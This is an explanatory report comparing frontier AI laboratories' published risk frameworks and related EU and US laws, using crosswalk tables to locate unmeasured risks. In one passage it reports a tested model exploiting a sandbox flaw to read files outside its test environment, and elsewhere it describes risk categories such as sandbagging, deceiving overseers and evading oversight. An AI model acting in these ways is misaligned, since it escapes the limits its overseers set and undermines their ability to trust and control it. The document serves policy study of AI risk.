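# Comparing frontier AI laboratories' risk lists to find risks that nobody measures

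## What the laboratories' risk lists are and why they are compared

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, publish lists of the dangers they watch for in their own models. Typical entries are help with biological weapons, automated hacking and the loss of human control over an AI system. The lists only partly overlap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds for dangerous AI, none of which concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind also has a cyber category, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

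Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with the law. A reader who missed that document might conclude that the company ignores hacking. Comparing risk lists largely means working out whether a company has put a missing risk under another heading or nobody is watching it. The aim is to find measurement gaps, meaning risks for which no public evaluation gives evidence that could change a decision. An evaluation here is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes in use.

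### Three kinds of document

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Its core is a risk taxonomy, which lists and defines categories of risk. For each category, the framework sets out what the company plans to do if a model becomes dangerous in that way. Frameworks contain no test results and often little about the tests. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Frameworks also leave out lesser harms, which Anthropic handles through its usage policy and its research on social impacts, and OpenAI through the rest of its safety work.

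Laboratories publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and also describes its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with tighter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from chemical weapons to the model's own welfare. It puts cyber results in a separate chapter from the tests that Anthropic runs under its main policy, so someone who read only the policy would miss that chapter. The November card has the same arrangement, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A card describes only one release at one moment. Anthropic assesses overall risk across models in separate Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

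The results come from test suites. Many of these are benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of test items with a scoring rule. A typical example is ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built with several universities and laboratories. It consists of 869 real software flaws. For each one, an AI agent receives the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn these into a working attack that reads a secret stored outside its authorised area.

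A test suite doesn't include an account of how much a score matters, so a high score shows little until someone states what it is evidence of. In another test, on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98%). Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The upper tier is for models that conduct whole operations autonomously and develop novel attacks, and Anthropic had not yet seen novel offensive capability. The Firefox test also ran without the browser's process sandbox, one of the defences a real attacker would have to beat.

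### Capability, propensity, harm and threshold

All these documents use four ideas: capability, propensity, harm and threshold. Driving has examples of each. A car that can reach 200 km/h has that capability even if it never leaves the garage. A driver who speeds whenever the road is empty has a propensity to speed. A pedestrian's broken leg after a collision is a harm. The blood-alcohol limit is a threshold because lawmakers set it in advance and the police act when a driver reaches it, whether or not anyone got hurt.

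For AI, capability means what a model can do when it or its user tries, such as writing the Firefox exploits. Propensity means what it tends to do unasked, such as deceiving people or inventing facts. Capability doesn't determine propensity, since a model that writes excellent exploits on request may never attack anything unprompted, and a weak model may often invent facts. Evidence on propensity is often thinner and more anecdotal than evidence on capability. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, for instance, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

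Laboratories aim to prevent harm, so they cannot wait for it to happen before measuring risk. Most of them test a model's capabilities and infer what harm it might cause using a threat model, which is a plausible pathway from those capabilities to people getting hurt. This inference can overestimate harm if attackers lack something else they need, or underestimate it if harm comes through a pathway that nobody considered.

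A threshold in a framework is the level of capability or risk at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model named Astra might reach that level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person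 guiding each step.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, from companies as different as the chip maker NVIDIA, the South Korean internet firm Naver and the large American laboratories.

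METR found a common core of three threat models: biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The frameworks differ on other risks. Only some companies evaluate whether a model could copy itself across servers and keep itself running, persuade people on a large scale, or feign good behaviour while its developers watch. NVIDIA and Cohere also list more ordinary harms, such as unlawful discrimination, which most of the other companies leave to different policies. Only nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds.

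The lists also change quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. METR's survey lists cyber operations among Anthropic's risks, which was a fair summary of version 2.2, but version 3.0, issued two months after the survey, no longer mentioned them. OpenAI's list may change next. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026. A comparison of frameworks therefore needs a version number and a date on every entry.

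### The lists in law

Until 2025 a company could put whatever it liked on its list. Two sets of rules have since limited that choice. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace both back to the voluntary frameworks.

The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", without much detail on how. The line for these models currently stands at 10^25 floating-point operations of training, a measure of the computing that went into the model. The detail is in the EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must always assess:

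- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN)
- cyber offence
- loss of control, in which humans become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system
- harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. They have to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and the standard example of a propensity is hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. They then write a framework and, for each model, a report, both of which resemble the voluntary documents.

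Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way, and those that sign are presumed to comply. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI voiced support. The four risks extended existing practice, since no company's framework covered all of them comprehensively in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

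It is less certain how much of this paperwork outsiders will see. AI Frontiers says that companies must publish summaries, but CSET quotes wording from the Code that supports a narrower reading. Under that wording, companies publish summaries only when a model may pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as is needed to assess or mitigate the risk. The Code also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. This exemption is awkward for loss of control, because much of the danger lies in those models.

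Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The act does not list manipulation, which is one of the EU's four risks.

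New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The companies set their own thresholds far higher than these numbers. By "severe harm" OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for things like existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and adds in a footnote that the company deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. If a model carried out a cyberattack without supervision and 200 people died, the event would be well above California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. Two documents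 can therefore use nearly the same words for a risk even though one covers many disasters that the other doesn't.

Because of legal requirements, a laboratory can now also have more than one risk list, and anyone comparing laboratories has to decide which to use. To satisfy SB 53, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept its older policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. By September 2026 it was also using the compliance framework for the EU Code.

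### What a crosswalk is

The basic tool for the comparison is a crosswalk, a table that shows how each category in one list relates to the categories in another. Each cell is the entry for one risk in one document. The small example below compares Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework with Google DeepMind's categories as METR lists them.

| Risk | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
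|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | "Automated R&D in key domains" | "AI Self-improvement" | "Machine Learning R&D" |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category, no threshold | Part of "CBRN" |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No category | "Harmful Manipulation" |

A mismatch in such a table can reflect a difference in names, a deliberate exclusion or an oversight. In the top row, the companies mostly use different names for the same concern, that AI could accelerate its own development. Their thresholds differ more. A doubling of the pace of AI progress can meet Anthropic's threshold, whereas OpenAI's Critical level includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

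OpenAI deliberately leaves nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list of risks, and it explains why. It sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria: the route to harm is plausible, the harm is severe, the danger is new compared with the tools of 2021, the damage is immediate or irreversible, and the capability is measurable. Risks that fall short can become "research categories", which OpenAI studies further. The measurability criterion keeps a danger off the main list if nobody knows how to test for it, and its absence then gives everyone less reason to build a test.

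Anthropic's blank in the same row is harder to interpret. The company removed nuclear and radiological risks from its policy in February 2026 without explanation. Williams and Freund make a reasonable guess that it may have come to see them as unlikely to end in catastrophe. The compliance framework still covers both. The manipulation row is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's September system card refers to a threshold for harmful manipulation that is not in the policy.

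An oversight is difficult to prove because a company leaves no record of a risk it never considered. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that Meta's framework omitted loss of control. Meta may have overlooked the risk or may have thought it too remote to include. An omission can fairly be called an oversight only if a search finds neither the same risk under another name nor a stated reason for leaving it out.

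## Choosing the documents and recording what each one lists

Whether a risk looks missing depends on which documents are compared and which versions were in force at the time. Cyberattacks, for example, were in one version of Anthropic's policy but not the next. A comparison therefore starts with choosing the documents, establishing their dates and copying down the categories under their original names.

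### Which documents to include

A document belongs in the comparison if the developer wrote it, names risks in it, and commits to addressing them. Frontier safety frameworks qualify, as do the compliance documents that some companies now write for California and the EU. System cards are used later, as evidence of testing, because a company may test for more or fewer risks than it has committed to monitor.

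The table leaves out rules about how models should behave and how customers may use them, but these are still useful to consult because companies sometimes move a risk into them. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and it now deals with the risk partly through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, so its rules on persuasion may have changed while the framework stayed as it was.

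Titles are a poor guide to what a document contains. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, is a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The six reports of such behaviour that came with it are useful evidence about propensity, but the document is not a list of risks, so it gets no row. Microsoft and OpenAI also each have a document called "Frontier Governance Framework". Microsoft's is its main safety policy, whereas OpenAI wrote its own to meet legal requirements and has a separate main policy.

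Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published little or nothing to compare by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, lists six with no policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Some of these eight companies may test for dangerous capabilities in private.

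Three of those six companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, are Chinese. The mark "not listed" should mean that a company wrote a list and left the risk off it, so Zhipu AI, which had published no list by December 2025, has no row. The index also covers only organisations that signed. It does not include DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, or any Chinese research institutes. The absence of a Chinese row therefore reflects the limits of the index and does not show that nobody in China has drawn up such a list.

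### Fixing the version and the date

Companies date their documents differently. Anthropic gives the date a version takes effect, which is 8 July 2026 for version 3.4. OpenAI gives the date of the last update, which is 15 April 2025 for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a publication date of 17 April 2026. OpenAI's newer legal document opens with no date or version number, and its date of 28 May 2026 comes only from the announcement by OpenAI (2026).

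Anthropic's policy changes fastest. From February to July 2026 a new version took effect every 34 days on average. Few of these changes affect a list of risks, as the history kept by Anthropic (2026) makes clear:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified what the company means by AI doubling the rate of progress.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust that helps to govern the company request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.
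- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

None of the three added or removed a category. A careful record therefore has two dates for each document, one for the version and one for the last change to its list. Without the second date, every new version looks like a reason to start again. Anthropic makes changes fairly easy to check because it keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions.

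OpenAI presents the opposite problem, because it has kept the same version of its framework since April 2025 while its models have outgrown it. OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still applying that version when Astra reached the level for cyberattacks. OpenAI says the rewrite it had announced in August is meant to reflect future models and the environments they work in.

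None of the nine posts that appeared on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 was a new Preparedness Framework. Those posts don't cover most of September or the weeks after 9 November. Version 2 is the latest known version, but anyone reusing its entries should first check for a newer one.

Google falls between the two. It has published four versions since May 2024 and has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Even at that pace, a comparison is soon out of date. METR's December 2025 survey used Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, and both had been replaced by the end of April. Other companies revise less often. METR recorded updates for only four of the twelve policies in its index, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Frequent revision makes a company's list harder to keep current, and the most capable models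 come largely from the companies that revise most often.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google list

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four categories. The first two concern making chemical and biological weapons. One is for "non-novel" weapons and covers help for people with basic training, and the other is for "novel" weapons and covers work that would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", covers systems that could sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies, where they might influence how their successors are trained. The fourth is "Automated R&D in key domains".

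The fourth entry's "key domains" include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic's evaluations cover only AI research for now. Shortening the entry to "automated AI research" in the record would match those evaluations but omit the other domains listed.

These categories form the left-hand column of a table of recommendations for the whole industry. The next column contains Anthropic's own plans, and the last lists what every frontier developer should be able to show. Anthropic states that it cannot commit on its own to meeting the standards in the last column. So an entry on this list means that Anthropic considers the risk catastrophic and has a plan for it, but has not promised to keep it below a fixed level. Each Risk Report must cover at least these threats and explain how the company chose what to assess.

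OpenAI has two lists within one framework. The "Tracked Categories" are Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement, and OpenAI measures them for every release that the framework covers. The five "Research Categories" are:

- Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- Sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use
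- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, the ability of a model to survive, copy itself and acquire resources
- Undermining Safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- Nuclear and Radiological

OpenAI already has requirements based on two of these five research categories, although neither category has a threshold of its own. The requirements apply when a model reaches the High or Critical level in any tracked category, as Astra does in cyber. Because of Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI then requires a report on the model's safeguards against misalignment. Because of the category on undermining safeguards, it also requires those safeguards to withstand any ability to undermine them that its researchers have found.

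Google sorts its list by who causes the harm. Under misuse it lists CBRN, Cyber, and Harmful Manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A separate heading, "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment", covers models that speed up AI development or undermine human control. In version 3.0, machine-learning research and misalignment were separate domains, and misalignment was exploratory. Version 3.1 merged them and dropped that label. Counting domains over time would therefore show a drop from five to four, even though Google removed no risk and, if anything, firmed up its treatment of misalignment.

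The number of categories is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic and Google each have four categories and OpenAI has eight, but only Google's include manipulation. Anthropic also splits one subject across two categories, while OpenAI and Google each cover it within a single category. The entries in two lists have to be broken down to a similar scope before the lists can be compared.

### Companies with two lists

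Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain a voluntary framework and a legal one. Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, so its Frontier Compliance Framework covers the further legal requirements.

The division is newer at OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one the company keeps under the EU Code of Practice. The document's headings are the EU's four risks. When OpenAI introduced it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The full EU framework may contain more than the public summary.

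Reading only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leads to several mistakes. The framework has no category for manipulation, so a reader might report that OpenAI doesn't recognise it as a severe risk, although the company's legal document names it. The framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons only among its research topics, while the legal document puts them under CBRN. The legal document also applies from about 50 deaths, far below the voluntary framework's threshold for "severe harm".

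Reading only the Frontier Governance Framework misleads in the other direction, because OpenAI has developed its four equal-looking headings to very different degrees. Cyber offence and CBRN each have three capability tiers, while manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The CBRN heading includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the tiers that describe serious help with weapons mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI is still working out how to model nuclear and radiological threats.

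Some entries on the voluntary list are also harder to find in the legal document. AI Self-improvement, one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, has no heading of its own and appears under loss of control. Sandbagging and acquiring resources appear only as examples of what a model at some tier might do, so a person working from the headings would conclude that OpenAI had dropped both.

The two frameworks do not cover the same models. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to important AI agents that it uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. The processes in the OpenAI legal document apply to released models, but they apply to internal models only in some cases that concern models getting around oversight. A capable hacking model that never left the company could therefore fall under the cyber category in the Preparedness Framework but not in the legal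 document.

The same mistakes are simpler in Anthropic's case. Only its voluntary policy omits cyber offence and nuclear and radiological weapons. Automated research is not one of the compliance framework's four headings, but in the voluntary policy it is the threshold for the company's strictest measures, including compulsory outside review of some Risk Reports.

It makes sense to merge each pair but record which document every entry came from, because the entries are not equally binding. The passages of SB 53 that METR quotes require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that ignored a risk in its legal document could be breaking the law. Ignoring a risk that appears only in its voluntary policy would mainly be a broken promise, and the company can rewrite that policy at any time.

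Agreement between legal documents is also weaker evidence than agreement between voluntary ones. A comparison with the text in METR's survey shows that OpenAI's definitions of cyber offence and CBRN follow the EU Code almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the EU's wording with a list of crimes from California's law: murder, assault, extortion and theft. If every company that signs the Code lists the same four risks, the match will mostly reflect what the Code's drafters chose. Anthropic and OpenAI both put biological weapons on their voluntary lists without a statute requiring it, though they do read and borrow from each other's policies.

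Google's Frontier Safety Framework alone includes something close to each of the EU's four risks, so a reader who opened only that document would make fewer mistakes than one who opened only one document from another pair.

### Five more companies

The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA come from METR's survey and show their policies as of December 2025. Such policies can change a lot in a year, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so it may have a new policy under another name. These rows deserve less confidence than those for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

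Meta lists two risks: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. Its cybersecurity category is unusually broad and includes large-scale fraud and scams. Meta's framework mentions automated AI research only as something that could strengthen a model's other capabilities, which testers should allow for. METR does not count it as a separate threat.

xAI also has two headings, but they are much larger. Malicious use takes in CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control stands beside it. For the latter xAI proposes to measure how often its models lie under pressure and how readily they flatter users. Microsoft has three categories: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research. Amazon's three are almost the same, with automated AI research in place of autonomy.

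NVIDIA's list consists of cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. Which of these risks apply to a model depends on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Unlike the other lists, NVIDIA's is not confined to catastrophes, so its entry on manipulation may refer to something milder than Google's, which concerns harm on a severe scale.

### The table

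Some of these entries are firm and others provisional, and a plain yes or no would hide the difference. METR's summary of threat models has this weakness. It includes cyber operations for Anthropic, although version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy kept them on a separate list for further investigation, with no threshold. It also includes manipulation and misalignment for Google, which called both exploratory at the time. But it omits all five of OpenAI's research categories, which had a comparable status. METR explains the details in the surrounding text, but someone who copied only the summary would conclude that Google was watching for misaligned models and that OpenAI was not.

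The table below has a third mark for this reason. "Listed" means that the company names the risk as one it manages. "Listed as exploratory" means that the company calls the entry exploratory, assigns it to research or says that its approach is still under development. "Not listed" applies only to that document, and doesn't indicate whether the company's other documents list the risk or why this one doesn't.

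| Document | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI research | Misalignment or loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (for SB 53) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
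| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Listed | Listed as exploratory | Listed | Listed | Listed as exploratory | Not listed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Listed | Listed as exploratory | Listed | Listed | Listed as exploratory | Listed as exploratory |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed as exploratory |
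| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (as of December 2025) | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (as of December 2025) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
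| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (as of December 2025) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Several cells involve judgement. CBRN has two columns because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta treat its parts differently, so a company that lists "CBRN" gets a mark in both. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts as automated research but not as loss of control, because the levels that METR quotes describe how much work a model can do alone and don't mention a model that resists its developer. Another reader could reasonably decide otherwise. OpenAI's four research categories on autonomy, replication, sandbagging and safeguards share a single cell, so the table leaves out much of their detail.

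The least certain entry is the one for manipulation in Anthropic's compliance framework. The row records the four headings Anthropic used for SB 53. Anthropic has since also used the framework for the EU Code, which requires companies to cover manipulation, so the current version may well include it.

The four documents from Anthropic and OpenAI have six "not listed" cells when counted separately. Combining each company's two documents leaves only one, the doubtful one about manipulation. A comparison based on voluntary policies alone would have reported four omissions, three of them by Anthropic, even though three of the four risks are listed in the same company's other document.

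All eight companies list chemical and biological weapons and cyber offence. Five list automated AI research, four list misalignment or loss of control in some form, and only three list manipulation, two of them as an exploratory entry. These last three risks are the natural place to look for measurement gaps, though a company's list can omit risks it tests for and include risks it doesn't.

### How much the policies have in common

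Two companies can name the same risk but commit to different things if one sets thresholds and a testing schedule and the other states only a general intention. METR compared the commitments in all twelve policies by checking each for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to limit misuse of released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
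| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

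Half of the policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's has the fewest, with four. Every company describes safeguards and some form of oversight, but the elements that concern measurement are among the least common. Five policies have no commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities. Without one, a low score on a dangerous-capability test may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts.

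The policies have fewer threats in common than METR's description of a common core suggests. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons in some form, and ten cover cyberattacks, or eleven if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Automated AI research, the third member of the core, is listed as a threat in only six, though it is common among the largest developers.

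METR counted whether each document contained an element. This is a fair way to compare documents that differ so much in length and style, but it doesn't measure how strong a commitment is. For example, in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, the company committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to pausing in all of them. A new count would probably still include Anthropic's conditions for halting, even though they now depend on what other companies are doing.

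## Breaking each category into parts that can be compared

Two companies can list the same risk but mean different things by it, partly because they use the same words for different levels of danger. At OpenAI, "Critical" is the higher of two levels, and in biology it includes a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. Google's "Critical Capability Level" for CBRN weapons describes help for people with low or medium resources, so it is much closer to OpenAI's lower level, "High". Meta also has levels called "High" and "Critical", but it rates a model in the form in which it plans to release it, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included all three companies. The same model could therefore get a lower rating from Meta as a closed service than as a set of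 weights that anyone can download.

Headings can also mislead when they group different risks together. In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, partly because it measures self-improvement with different tests from the other two. Google's heading for machine-learning research and misalignment includes a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. This level has little to do with the speed of research, so no single category on OpenAI's list matches the whole heading.

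### Six parts of a category

It is easier to compare two categories after splitting each into six parts:

- who acts, such as a novice, a well-funded team or the model itself
- what the model contributes, for instance advice, scarce expertise or the whole job
- the harm, such as the release of a pathogen
- how severe the harm must be before it counts
- the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model
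- the setting, which is either public release or use inside the company

Google's entry for harmful manipulation is fairly easy to break into parts. The actor is someone misusing the model, and the model contributes the ability to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The harm is whatever results from those changes on a "severe scale", for which Google gives no figure. The baseline is a world without generative AI. The setting is public release, because Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it makes a model available outside the company.

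The baseline a model is compared with can determine whether any model ever crosses a risk threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 20% more help than people could get without the model, and each new model gives 10% more help than the best one already available. If the company measures from a fixed year, the second model crosses the threshold, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. No model ever crosses it if the company compares each one with whatever is already available, even though the help has grown by 61% after five models. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". It found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all compare a model with existing tools, while Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. But a fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that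 have nothing to do with AI.

A company can also use one baseline for its threshold and another for its decision to release. Google measures how much a model helps with misuse compared with a world without generative AI, but when judging whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar system without comparable ones, provided it confirms that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully and discloses the change. A crosswalk therefore needs to record both baselines.

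The setting matters most for unreleased models. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an unreleased model if it poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. An unusual ability to help with biological weapons doesn't trigger this requirement. Google similarly requires deployment safeguards for risky internal uses in its AI research category but not in its misuse categories, where it relies on background checks, access restrictions and the security of the model's weights.

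Some cells will have no explicit answer to record. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often leave implicit what counts as risk, why a threshold is where it is, and how a test result translates into severity or likelihood. "Not stated" is the right entry in such cases, because a guess could record an agreement between two companies that neither expressed.

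### Five relations between categories

IR 8477, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on relating one standard to another, includes a method based on set theory. The analyst treats each entry as a set and identifies which of five relations holds between two sets. For risk lists, a set can contain the situations that a category covers or, for a threshold, the models that would cross it.

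| Relation of A to B | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B cover the same cases | A result for one holds for the other |
| Narrower | Every case of A is a case of B, but B has others | A model that crosses A has crossed B, but one that stays below A may still have crossed B |
| Broader | Every case of B is a case of A, but A has others | A model that stays below A has stayed below B, but one that crosses A may not have crossed B |
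| Overlapping | A and B share some cases, and each has others | A result carries over only if it concerns a shared case |
| Unrelated | A and B share no cases | Nothing carries over |

If two entries define the same risk but label it differently, they differ only in name. If an entry is unrelated to everything on another company's list, that list is missing the risk.

Category A falls within category B only if each of A's six parts falls within the matching part of B. If A is narrower in one part and broader in another, the two overlap, provided they have something in common in every part. If they have nothing in common in one or more parts, they are unrelated. An earlier baseline counts as broader because more of a model's help then counts as new. A threshold containing "or" has to be split into its branches before it is compared.

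If A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, A and C may still share nothing, so a full comparison of the eight companies in the main table would need 28 pairings for every risk. NIST also asks for the basis of each relation, which can be similar wording, similar meaning or similar function. Function matters most for thresholds, because different models can cross two thresholds that have nearly the same wording.

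### Biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies that update their lists most carefully, have six thresholds for biological weapons between them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Google's cover all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Threshold | Who acts | What the model contributes | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
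| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated | Potentially "catastrophic", no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Expertise that only a few hundred specialists have | The best AI models of 2023 | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |
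| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | Help to develop a novel threat, or the whole production process | Not stated | Potentially millions of deaths |
| Google, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Extra help in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe" |
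| Google, critical | People with low to medium resources | Extra help in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "Severe", no figure |

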